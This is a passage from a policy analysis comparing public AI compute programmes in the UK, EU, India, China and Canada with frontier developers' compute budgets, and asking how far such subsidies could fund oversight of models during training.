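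The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published by what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), pledged over £1 billion to expand AIRR from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 by 2030. Annual investment would pass £300 million in 2029. The new capacity would come from purpose-built supercomputers and commercial cloud providers, and private companies might help to build and run it. The Starmer government, which made the pledge, has since left office. The roadmap also commits up to £750 million to a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Salmon reports that Labour and the Conservative government it replaced in 2024 argued at length over whether anyone had set money aside for an Edinburgh machine.

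AIRR's 21 exaFLOPS is more than five times the 3.77 that NAIRR had in August 2025, mostly because the two figures were calculated differently. Divided among the 6,472 chips in Isambard-AI and Dawn, the British figure implies over 3,000 trillion operations per second per chip, while the conversion behind the American figure implies about 750 trillion. Chips run much faster when they calculate with less precise numbers, and the British total evidently assumes lower precision. The Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI are close relatives of the H100, so by chip count the two programmes were about the same size in 2025.

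A twentyfold expansion from that base would give Britain more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. The real increase could be smaller, because the newest chips can calculate at even lower precision, and the government could reach 420 exaFLOPS with less useful capacity by measuring their speed at that precision.

Some of the money will also have to go on keeping pace with supercomputers elsewhere. In November 2025 Isambard-AI was the 11th most powerful supercomputer in the world and Dawn the 92nd. A year later they had fallen to 15th and 117th.

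The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which now oversees AIRR, commissioned the consultants London Economics to evaluate the programme's first phase. They found that 43 universities had run 414 projects, and that capacity had been enough to meet demand. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. That is encouraging, but users have some reason to speak well of free computing, and their answers cannot establish what they would have done without it. The consultants also warned that demand was starting to reach the system's limits as Sovereign AI, the government's fund for AI startups, allocated more computing time.

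### The British access routes

AIRR has offered computing through several routes, with very different limits.

| Route | Who can apply | Largest grant | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Universities, companies, charities and public bodies | 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | Open |
| Innovator | Universities, companies and other organisations | 150,000 GPU-hours | Replaced by the open access call |
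| AI for Science call | Research teams in priority fields | 1 million GPU-hours over 6 months | Finished |
| AI open access call | Universities, companies and public bodies | 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months | Closed in July 2026 |
| Cloud pilot | Small and medium-sized companies | £400,000 of cloud credits | Closed in July 2026 |
| Sovereign AI | UK AI startups | 1 million GPU-hours | Initial round closed |

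The Gateway route is the easiest. Officials review each application lightly and aim to have successful applicants on the machine within two months. According to the UKRI guidance, they consider whether the project is within AIRR's remit, whether access would add value, and whether anything in the compliance information raises concern. A grant of 10,000 GPU-hours is enough to run four or five chips continuously for three months. That is small by commercial standards, but nearly enough to train RubricEM, the research assistant that took 10,368 GPU-hours.

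Rapid Access gives companies twice as much compute for developing early versions of AI products. UKRI tells applicants that this route, like the other supercomputer routes, provides no cash.

Under the Innovator route, officials released large grants in stages. Applicants without an earlier AIRR award had to spend their first month proving that their plans were workable, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours, before UKRI would release the rest. The test checked whether a team could use the machine properly and had nothing to do with safety, but it gave AIRR's managers practice in withholding computing time until a user met a condition.

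The biggest grants have come through competitive calls with a scientific theme. UKRI set aside 8 million GPU-hours for the AI for Science call, in which each project could request between 200,000 and 1 million. The later *AI open access call* had the same total budget, enough for only five projects at the maximum of 1.4 million GPU-hours each, or 160 at the minimum of 50,000.

Applicants to the open access call reviewed one another's proposals, up to five each, and anyone who failed to submit their reviews on time lost their own place in the call. Reviewers considered a project's scientific promise and ambition, its need for more computing, and how the team would handle ethical questions and conduct its research responsibly. Officials then sorted the proposals into three tiers. They gave priority to the top tier and could use a partial lottery to choose among proposals of similar quality.

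The call's priorities were engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. Oversight research was not among them. A team testing debate as a training method could have argued that its project belonged under AI for scientific discovery, which included new algorithms and software tools, but it would have competed with teams whose work fitted the call much more obviously. The Gateway route has a broader remit and no scientific theme, but its grants are at most a 140th of the size.

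In July 2026 the UK government also tried giving companies credit with commercial cloud providers. Its *Cloud access call* offered up to £400,000 each to about 20 small and medium-sized firms, or some £8 million in all, and accepted applications for just one week. Assessors scored each application partly on additionality, meaning what difference the support would make. This is the right test for any subsidy, although companies that want free computing have good reason to say they could not manage without it. The pilot also included help from research software engineers at the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory. No other route advertised skilled labour along with the machine time, though the engineers' job is to get software running, not to judge a model's answers.

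### How much must a company pay itself?

Universities can use AIRR for free, but companies have to pay part of the cost because British subsidy rules limit how much of a project the state can cover. The computing award can make up only a certain percentage of the project's total eligible costs, which include the value of the computing.

| Company size | Feasibility studies and industrial research | Experimental development |
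|---|---|---|
| Micro or small | 70% | 45% |
| Medium | 60% | 35% |
| Large (Gateway only) | 50% | 25% |

Suppose a small company wants computing worth £70,000. If its project counts as industrial research, the total costs must be at least £100,000, of which the company pays £30,000. If the project counts as experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, the total must be about £156,000, of which the company pays £86,000.

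The effect on oversight depends on how much of the work people do. In the invented example from the previous section, a training episode cost $1.00 when people checked 1% of episodes: $0.50 for computing, to run the model and its AI overseers, and $0.50 for human labour. If wages for checking count as an eligible cost, a small company doing industrial research could get all of its computing free, because $0.50 is below the 70% ceiling of $0.70.

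If people checked only 0.1% of episodes, the cost per episode would fall to $0.55, of which $0.50 would still be computing. The ceiling would be about $0.39, so the company would have to buy the other $0.11 of computing itself. It would still spend less of its own money, about $0.16 an episode compared with $0.50, but the state would cover a smaller share of its computing even though the project would rely more on computing. A scheme meant to help companies replace human checks with AI checks would quickly reach this ceiling.

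Large companies face the tightest limits. They can get at most 10,000 GPU-hours through the Gateway route, and the schemes that offer companies more compute are for small and medium-sized firms. Frontier developers therefore have almost nothing to gain from AIRR as it stands.

### Sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is a £500 million government fund that works like a venture capital firm. It invests in British AI startups and can give them time on AIRR, help with visas, and introductions to public bodies that might buy their products. Each startup can receive up to 1 million fully funded GPU-hours, fifty times the Rapid Access limit.

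The fund named its first six recipients in April 2026. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes their work:

- Prima Mente builds models of biology to study brain diseases such as Alzheimer's.
- Cosine makes coding agents for defence and regulated industries.
- Cursive is developing agents that keep learning as people use them.
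- Doubleword provides software for running AI models, including tools for businesses to audit them.
- Twig Bio is training a model to design microbes for manufacturing.
- Odyssey builds "world models", which learn to simulate physical surroundings from images and sound.

A seventh company, Callosum, received the fund's first equity investment. Officials chose the other six, which received computing, for their strategic relevance, technical quality, potential to grow and need for computing. Officials expected to give out computing worth tens of millions of pounds over the year.

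Sovereign AI also secured a right of first refusal with some of the six companies, which lets it invest before others if they later raise money. The government presents this as a way for the public to share in the value that its computing helps create. The condition is financial and gives the fund no say in how a company trains or checks its models. But it shows that startups will accept conditions in return for GPU-hours, at least when those conditions may bring them more investment.

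Demand quickly exceeded supply. By June 2026 the fund had received over 200 applications for a total of more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Meeting those requests would have occupied all of Isambard-AI for about 17 months. In response, the fund doubled the computing available to startups, but it did not publish the number of GPU-hours before or after the increase. The initial round has since closed, but new awards continue. In November 2026 Potential Sciences, which uses AI and physics to help design medicines, received an investment and AIRR time, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026).

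This excess demand gives the government some bargaining power. When startups request far more computing than is available, officials can reject those that refuse a condition and still allocate all of it. They would have much less power over a frontier developer with its own data centres.

"Trust & assurance" is one of six focus areas for the computing offer, along with efficient computing, new kinds of model, health, scientific discovery and technology with both civilian and military uses. Sovereign AI's *Procurement*, the page that sets out the offer, does not define the term. A company that sells tools for testing or monitoring AI could presumably apply under it. Of the first six companies, Doubleword is the closest match because it has audit tools, but its main business is making models cheaper and easier to run.

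Sovereign AI supports oversight more directly through a separate scheme, under which public bodies buy new AI products from startups. One of its first four challenges is to make AI agents safe enough for organisations to adopt. Companies can propose ways to assess the risks of a particular agent, or to reduce them with monitoring and controls. The scheme's budget for all challenges rose from £100 million in September 2026 to £180 million by late November. The contracts pay cash, which a company could spend on people as well as machines, and suppliers keep the rights to what they develop. However, the contracts fund work on agents already in use, not closer supervision during training.

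### Does any British route require oversight?

No published AIRR guidance requires users to have people or other models check the outputs of the models they train. Companies must instead follow the subsidy rules and declare their costs. Startups backed by Sovereign AI undergo due diligence (a background check on the company) and must obey the law, including copyright law. Firms in the cloud pilot must follow its security procedures and can face civil or criminal penalties if they don't.

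The ethics criterion in the open access call is the closest thing to an oversight condition. Applicants had to explain what ethical issues their project raised and how they would manage them, and reviewers scored the answers. The criterion did not require teams to check their models' outputs carefully, though a team could have promised to do so to score well. Even a good plan might not lead to any checking once the project is running. The full terms of an award come with UKRI's offer letter, and users accept them when they first log in to the machine. A new condition could be added to those terms without changing the hardware or the application process.

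AIRR's managers already set usage quotas over the life of a project, and they can pause anyone's access to make room for urgent national needs. They also ask users for information afterwards. For example, companies in the cloud pilot agree to surveys and interviews about their progress and results, although they can withdraw from the evaluation at any point. These powers serve fair access and value for money. Using them to enforce oversight would raise other problems, including how an official could tell whether a check was any good.

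Only the AI Security Institute's share of AIRR is reserved for safety work. The institute is the government body that tests advanced models and leads the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research. The DSIT roadmap guarantees it dedicated computing for evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and studying the risks of frontier systems. Most of that work examines models that companies have already trained. But the institute decides how to divide its computing, in line with its mission, so it could probably give some to research on supervising models during training without new rules.

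## What do the EU and other governments offer, and on what terms?

The EU supports AI computing through two schemes, AI Factories and AI Gigafactories. AI Factories resemble Britain's AIRR. The planned AI Gigafactories would be much larger private facilities, where governments would buy computing time and pass it on to users they choose.

### AI Factories

EuroHPC JU is setting up 19 AI Factories and 13 "antennas", smaller centres that support startups and small companies and connect them to a Factory's machines. Companies apply for computing time through one of three routes. The amounts below come from *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by IT4I, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

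| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours | Longest period | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Beginners and companies with small needs | 5,000 | 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small companies that already know supercomputers | 10,000 to 50,000 | 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large models or applications | 50,000 to 2.4 million | 12 months | About 2 weeks after a cut-off date |

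These terms are more generous than Britain's. The British Gateway route offers a fifth of the Fast Lane maximum and is meant to give users access within two months. A Large Scale grant of 2.4 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 270 GPUs for a year, is 70% larger than the largest in the British open access call. The Large Scale maximum dates from 2025 and may have changed. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* still describes Large Scale as the route for projects that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours, for up to a year.

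Startups and other small AI companies get free computing time if they use it for innovation, according to LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer centre in Finland. Other companies can pay for what they use. A frontier developer could therefore buy time at an AI Factory but would get none free through these routes.

Scientists and public bodies have a separate route, which is also open to companies taking part in EU-funded research projects. IT4I lists grants under this route as 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours over six months. A node is one server in a supercomputer, and at four AI chips per node, the range would be 80,000 to 360,000 GPU-hours. Even the smallest grant would cover the largest training run with AI judges described earlier, which took about 11,300 GPU-hours.

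Applicants can come from EU countries, other states that take part in EuroHPC JU, and some countries associated with EU research programmes. Britain is eligible, so a British startup could apply to both AIRR and an AI Factory.

The three company routes differ in size, speed and the experience they expect of users, but not in how users have to supervise their models. EuroHPC JU checks Playground applications for eligibility and technical fit in the order they arrive, and takes at most two working days, which is too short for a serious look at a training plan. Large Scale applications go through peer review, where a question about oversight would fit more easily. When an earlier call for AI projects opened, IT4I reported that its stated purpose was to support "ethical artificial intelligence", but that purpose doesn't by itself oblige users to check anything.

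### The gigafactory tender

In July 2026 EuroHPC JU invited consortia to bid for up to seven gigafactories. It measures them against JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful AI Factory machine, which has roughly the capacity of 24,000 H100s. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) describes two sizes of site.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
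|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU payments per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU payments per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

A consortium could open a large site with only about 5,500 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, because EuroHPC JU counts each one as 7.26 H100s.

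National governments must at least match the EU's payments. In each phase, the EU will pay no more than 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. To receive the full €200 million in the first phase, the consortium behind a large site would have to spend at least €1.18 billion on equipment. With another €200 million from national governments, public payments would equal 34% of the equipment cost. The consortium must cover the rest, plus the cost of the buildings and of running the site. EuroHPC JU expects each gigafactory to need at least €4 billion to €5 billion of investment.

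EU law allowed governments either to help pay for the equipment directly or to commit to buying computing time. EuroHPC JU chose to buy time. After signing a contract, a consortium has up to 18 months to get the site running, and EuroHPC JU pays nothing until the site passes a technical audit. Payments then run for five years. Private investors therefore carry the risk that a site opens late or never opens, but they can show their lenders a guaranteed customer.

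Only the first phase has firm funding, with €1 billion of EU money committed across the seven sites. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, contrasts the €1 billion with the €30 billion the EU hopes the plan will attract in total, €20 billion from private companies and €10 billion from EU and national budgets.

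### What the governments would buy

Governments will buy access to chips along with services, which EuroHPC JU sorts into three layers. Layer 1 is managed access to the hardware, for experts who bring their own software. Layer 2 adds ready-made tools for building and training models. Layer 3 offers finished AI services, including models the site already hosts. At large sites, 60% of the first public purchase will go to Layers 1 and 2 and 40% to Layer 3. At medium sites, the split is even.

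Layer 3 could help with oversight. If a site hosted a good open-weight judge, a government could cover the judging with compute time it had already bought, which would avoid the kind of shortage that held up RubricEM. The scheme would still not fund human judges.

The public share of each site may be small. One of EuroHPC JU's worked examples uses prices of €2.50 per chip-hour for Layer 2 and €3.50 for Layer 3. If a large site charged those prices per H100-equivalent, the average would be €2.90, and the first €400 million of public money would buy about 28 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A site with 40,000 H100-equivalents could supply 350 million a year, so governments would have about 8% of the time and other customers could buy the rest.

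The host country's half of that purchase would be nearly 14 million GPU-hours a year. Under guidance that EuroHPC JU wrote before the tender, each member state decides how to allocate and use its own share. The host government could therefore reserve a tenth of its share, about 1.4 million GPU-hours a year, for oversight research without asking the other 26 governments. That is as much as the largest single grant in Britain's open access call.

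Governments could also pool their computing time for one large project. For exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large general-purpose model, EuroHPC JU requires an operator to make its best efforts to provide the computing in a single block and give it priority. The two sides must agree on the timing, but this is the closest any European programme comes to the mechanism proposal (a) would need.

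### A slow start

EuroHPC JU first set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for AI gigafactory bids. In October the deadline moved to 3 December because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of low interest, since a consortium has little reason to submit a bid of up to 300 pages early.

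The next delay points more clearly to a problem with national funding. On 5 November EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit money, but it kept the December deadline for large sites. EuroHPC JU cannot select a gigafactory unless the host country has firmly promised its share of the first phase, so a strong consortium in a country with no money to offer would lose to a weaker one in a country that has committed its share.

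At least one group has announced a bid. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, the telecoms company Telia, and Skeleton want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. EuroHPC JU allows a gigafactory to spread across several countries, but at least one of its sites must eventually reach 75,000 H100-equivalents.

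EuroHPC JU originally planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have them operating within 18 months. On that timetable, the large sites would not open until the second half of 2028, and the medium ones will probably open later.

### What operators and users must accept

Most of the tender's conditions concern sovereignty, by which EuroHPC JU means Europe's ability to control the facility and the technology it depends on. European owners must control the company that leads each consortium. The site must be in the EU, and qualified staff must run its critical systems from there. The operator must store and process operational data in the EU and cannot subcontract core technical work to companies established outside it. The operator is also expected to have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software in use within four years of the facility's opening.

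Gigafactory projects must comply with the GDPR (the EU's data-protection law) and the AI Act (its main AI law). The AI Act applies to companies that sell AI models in the EU, wherever they train them, so this condition adds little to what a large developer already has to do.

Operators must screen everyone who asks to use the machines. If a customer from outside the EU could raise concerns about Europe's security or strategic interests, the operator needs approval from the site's Public Governance Body before giving that customer access. Major changes of ownership or purpose also need the body's approval. The body will monitor what types of users the site admits and how well the operator screens them, and it can suggest further measures.

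The rules are looser for "anchor customers", companies that commit to buying a large part of a site's capacity. EuroHPC JU expects some to be hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Anchor customers may run their part of the facility independently and sell services from it to their own clients, and those services can be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. Operators must still ensure that the final users of every chip go through screening, including the clients of an American cloud company.

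Screening covers who the users are and whether they pose a security risk, but not how they train their models. None of EuroHPC JU's minimum requirements or award criteria concerns the supervision of models during training. A frontier developer that rented time through a hyperscaler could pass the screening and then train a model with as much or as little supervision as it liked. It would receive no public grant, but it would benefit from a facility that public purchases had helped to build.

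EuroHPC JU uses the words "secure and trustworthy AI" to describe a gigafactory, but its requirements under that heading are mostly about protecting data. Bidders must explain, for example, how they will encrypt data, who can access it, and how they will separate sensitive work from other users' work. These measures could stop someone from stealing a model, but they would not show whether the model was honest.

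### Safety tools as a service

The tender lists guardrails and audit tools as products. Guardrails block or change unsafe inputs and outputs, and the audit tools help users show that they comply with laws such as the AI Act. Both belong to Layer 3, which EuroHPC JU aims mainly at public bodies and small companies without their own AI experts.

A hospital using a hosted model could benefit from both, but they mostly apply to finished models. A gigafactory could also host critics and judges for use during training, although EuroHPC JU does not ask bidders to do this.

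The scoring rules give bidders a modest reason to offer good safety tools. Layer 3 services together are worth at most 6.25 of the 100 points in the final score, and the safety and audit tools share those points with hosted models, support for AI agents and other features. A bidder for a large site can gain 5 points just by opening with 70,000 H100-equivalents instead of 40,000. EuroHPC JU could have given judging services their own category without changing anything else in the tender. It is now too late to do this in the first contracts, at least for the large sites, but the contracts let governments change the mix of layers in later purchases.

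### Doubts about demand and control

*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, questions whether European users will need facilities this large. Bidders have to show that customers are interested, but those customers do not have to be European. Open Future cites a European Commission estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for about 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. The companies best able to fill a gigafactory may therefore be the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce.

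Open Future raises a similar concern about investment. The Commission hopes to attract more than €20 billion of private money, and American investors already finance much of Europe's data-centre construction. A site could meet every rule about location and control and still depend on foreign customers and capital.

The official case is that governments cannot afford to build these facilities alone. EuroHPC JU argues that a guaranteed public customer helps attract private money by lowering the risk for investors. Large foreign customers can then keep a site solvent in its early years while European demand grows. Bidders must have a plan, with dates, for widening their customer base.

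That plan could be hard to carry out. If a hyperscaler has booked most of a site for years ahead, the operator will have little capacity left to sell to European startups. The investment figures also don't show how much investment public support added, since some of the €20 billion might have gone into European data centres without it.

Open Future's deeper objection is that the EU is choosing a direction for European AI by building at this scale before the demand exists. It is also doubtful that oversight research needs this scale, since AI Factory grants are already big enough for experiments like those described earlier. Proposal (b) would need a gigafactory mainly to test whether a method that works on small models still works on very large ones. Proposal (a) would benefit from the size, but the governments would control only a small part of the capacity.

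### India, China and Canada

Under the IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, private cloud companies supply the chips and the Indian government pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. By late 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 chips at an average subsidised price of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. Startups, universities and public bodies can apply.

Users still pay more than half the price under a discount of this kind, so they have a reason not to waste computing time. But the discount does not favour oversight. In the invented example from earlier, an episode used $0.20 of computing for ordinary training and $0.30 for AI overseers. A 40% discount would cut these to $0.12 and $0.18. The developer could spend the saving on more checking or more training, and the government would have no say in the choice. The Indian mission funds research on safe and trusted AI through a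 separate part of its budget, so it can support oversight work directly without attaching conditions to every user's computing.

In China, Shanghai and other cities give AI companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing time. China also has the national network of data centres and supercomputers that Nagar and Eaves describe. Vouchers let a city support local companies without owning a supercomputer, and they can bring customers to data centres with spare capacity. A city that wanted more oversight could issue vouchers valid only for approved judging services. The data centre would then have to distinguish those services from a company's other work. This would be easy if the data centre hosted the judge, but much harder if the company ran its own.

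In December 2024 Canada's government announced a strategy worth up to C$2 billion, with up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers and C$700 million to encourage companies and universities to build AI data centres. The remaining C$300 million is for a fund that helps small and medium-sized companies buy computing time. The fund pays about two-thirds of the cost if the supplier is Canadian and half if it is foreign.

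Canada's two rates are the closest model here for a subsidy that favours oversight. On a computing bill of C$900,000, a company would pay C$300,000 if it used a Canadian supplier and C$450,000 if it used a foreign one, so it has a strong reason to choose the Canadian supplier but doesn't have to. A government could likewise subsidise computing time for AI critics and judges at a higher rate than time for ordinary training. This would be harder to check, because an invoice shows Canadian officials the supplier's nationality, but an ordinary cloud bill shows only which chips a company rented and for how long, not what it used them for.

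## How large is public compute beside frontier AI budgets?

OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $137 million a day. Renting computing equal to the full capacity of Isambard-AI, the AIRR machine at Bristol, would cost about $95 million a year at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

A subsidy could matter even if it is small beside a frontier AI budget, because it only has to be large relative to the cost of the oversight it pays for. That cost depends on how much of a developer's computing goes to research and how much the oversight adds.

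### What the leading developers spend and use

The $50 billion figure comes from testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It is triple what the company spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Anthropic is not far behind. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year at that pace, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million, which happens to be the yearly cost of the full version of NAIRR that a federal task force proposed that year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending that much about every four days.

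Anthropic's spending overstates how much computing it got. It bought about $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, according to its stock-market filing, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

Counting chips avoids the problem of price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for the end of 2025, with 90% ranges.

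| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These figures cover the chips each developer uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

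The estimate for OpenAI is among the firmer ones. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that power into chips using Nvidia's sales mix and the power each type of server needs. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill gave 1.64 million (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). The Anthropic figure starts from a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, estimated Anthropic's power capacity. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's computing goes to its AI lab.

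This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison much, because even the lowest figure in the table, 0.55 million for SpaceXAI, is about 100 times the number of chips in Isambard-AI.

### Both sides in the same units

The next table converts public programmes and the two developers with known budgets into four units.

| | H100-equivalents | GPU-hours a year | Dollars a year | Training operations a year |
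|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Sovereign AI grant at the maximum | 114 | 1 million | $2 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| All of NAIRR, August 2025 | 5,000 | 44 million | $88 million | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| All of Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 47.7 million | $95 million | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |
| First-phase gigafactory purchases | 15,500 | 136 million | $460 million | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 10.4 billion | $40 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
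| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 15.3 billion | $50 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

Yearly supply in GPU-hours is the number of chips multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year, which assumes that every chip runs all the time. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips supply 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, so a grant of 1 million GPU-hours is about 2% of its yearly supply. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied that grant in 34 minutes. Startups had requested 67 million GPU-hours from Sovereign AI, which would take Isambard-AI 1.4 years to supply and would have taken OpenAI's chips about 38 hours.

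The dollar figures for NAIRR and the two British rows are market values at $2 per GPU-hour, not government spending. The gigafactory figure is based on actual commitments. If national governments match the EU's €1 billion at the minimum rate, the total is €2 billion over five years, or €400 million a year. At an assumed $1.15 to the euro, that is $460 million, about 1% of either developer's yearly rate. The GPU-hours in that row are calculated from the prices in EuroHPC JU's worked example, averaged over the mix of services at each type of site.

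The developers' chip counts date from December 2025 but their spending is from 2026, so dividing spending by chips would not give a price per chip. Both companies have added many chips since, so the table understates their current capacity.

The figure in the NAIRR row could be too high. Epoch AI rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second, its speed with 8-bit numbers. If NAIRR's published 3.77 exaFLOPS is also for 8-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1,900 H100s instead of 5,000.

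Training operations are the additions and multiplications in a training run. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ a second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. The table uses an assumed useful rate of 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. A million GPU-hours is 3.6 billion seconds, which gives 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. With no other users, Isambard-AI would take about a year and a half to reach that threshold, while OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could pass it in under two days.

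Operations are the least suitable of the four units for measuring oversight. When Denain and Wu estimated training costs, they assumed that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed, and that reinforcement learning uses only 5% to 20% because the model spends much of its time generating answers. At those rates, a million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning yields 1.8 to 7.1 × 10²³ operations, between an eighth and a half of the figure in the table. AI judges and critics also generate text, so a project that checks its model heavily will look small in operations even if it occupies as many chips as other projects.

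Solstice, the machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory, is far larger than anything in the table. If each of its 100,000 chips equals 2.53 H100s, the value Epoch AI uses for Nvidia's GB200, it will supply about 253,000 H100-equivalents, or 15% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. So governments can own machines large enough to matter to a frontier developer, although the Department of Energy plans other uses for this one.

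### Why the final training run is a poor yardstick

The cost of the final run, which produces the released model, is the number people quote most often. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that this cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and they expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. The EU's $460 million a year looks substantial beside a $1 billion run.

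Final training runs accounted for only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The pattern is similar at much smaller companies. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Based on the shares that Denain and Wu published in 2026, final runs accounted for about $32 million of MiniMax's spending and $27 million of Z.ai's.

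These shares are rough. MiniMax's falls from 22.6% to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. The shares also measure spending rather than computing operations, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs. Even so, final runs made up less than half of the total at all three companies.

The cost of oversight can differ tenfold depending on whether it applies only to final training runs or to all research computing. If checking had added 20% to the cost of OpenAI's final runs in 2024, the extra cost would have been $100 million, and a year of Isambard-AI, at $95 million, would have nearly covered it. If checking had added 20% to the cost of all research computing, the extra cost would have been $1 billion, and Isambard-AI would have covered less than a tenth of it.

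The larger figure is closer to what a developer would face if it took oversight seriously throughout its research. A team has to test debate or step-by-step checking before adding it to a final run, to find out which judge works, how often to call it and whether the model learns to fool it. Each test is a training run with its own overseers. Some experiments, such as tests of a new pretraining method, need no judge, so 20% overall would mean a good deal more than 20% on the experiments that involve reinforcement learning.

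Denain and Wu also point out that a company that learns from others what works can skip much of the exploration and build a similar model for a fraction of the original cost. A government that paid for one carefully overseen final run would be relying on exploration that someone else had funded, so the low price would be a poor guide to the cost of the next model.

### How much of an oversight bill could each programme cover?

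Developers do not publish what they spend on oversight, so an estimate has to start from their spending on research computing. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI. If the same split holds in 2026, the company will spend $25 billion on research computing. Oversight would cost $1.25 billion if it added 5% to that spending, $5 billion if it added 20%, and $25 billion if it added 100%.

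The next table shows how much of each bill a programme could cover if it gave OpenAI everything it had for a year.

| Public supply | Oversight adds 5% | Oversight adds 20% | Oversight adds 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Sovereign AI grant at the maximum | 0.16% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| All of NAIRR | 7% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| All of Isambard-AI | 8% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| First-phase gigafactory purchases | 37% | 9% | 1.8% |

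For Anthropic, with the same assumption about research and a budget of $40 billion, every share would be a quarter larger.

The result depends on the price of computing and research's share of the cloud bill, both of which are uncertain. Epoch AI cites long-term rental prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent in August 2025, and prices rose by around 30% in early 2026, so $1.50 to $3 is a reasonable range. OpenAI's $5 billion of research computing in 2024 was about three-quarters of its reported cloud bill. The even split for 2025 may understate research's share, since $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending that year went to Microsoft, according to TechSpot. If all of that paid for computing, it was about 65% of the cloud bill. With these ranges, Isambard-AI would cover between 1% and 3% of the bill in the 20% case.

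The three percentages are not forecasts. Measured overheads for AI judges range from almost nothing to nearly the whole cost of a small training run, and nobody outside the companies knows the average across a frontier developer's research. A 100% addition to all research computing seems very high, because if reinforcement learning took a fifth of that computing, doubling the amount it uses would add only 20% to the total.

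Even in the 5% case, which is the most favourable to a subsidy, the EU could cover 37% of one American company's bill only by giving that company every GPU-hour the EU and its member states plan to buy in the first phase. Covering the whole bill in the 20% case would cost $5 billion a year, as much as the US government pledged in July 2026 for AI across all government-backed research. Solstice could cover 66% to 89% of that bill if the Department of Energy gave up every other use of the machine, since its computing would be worth between $3.3 billion and $4.4 billion a year at $1.50 to $2 per GPU-hour.

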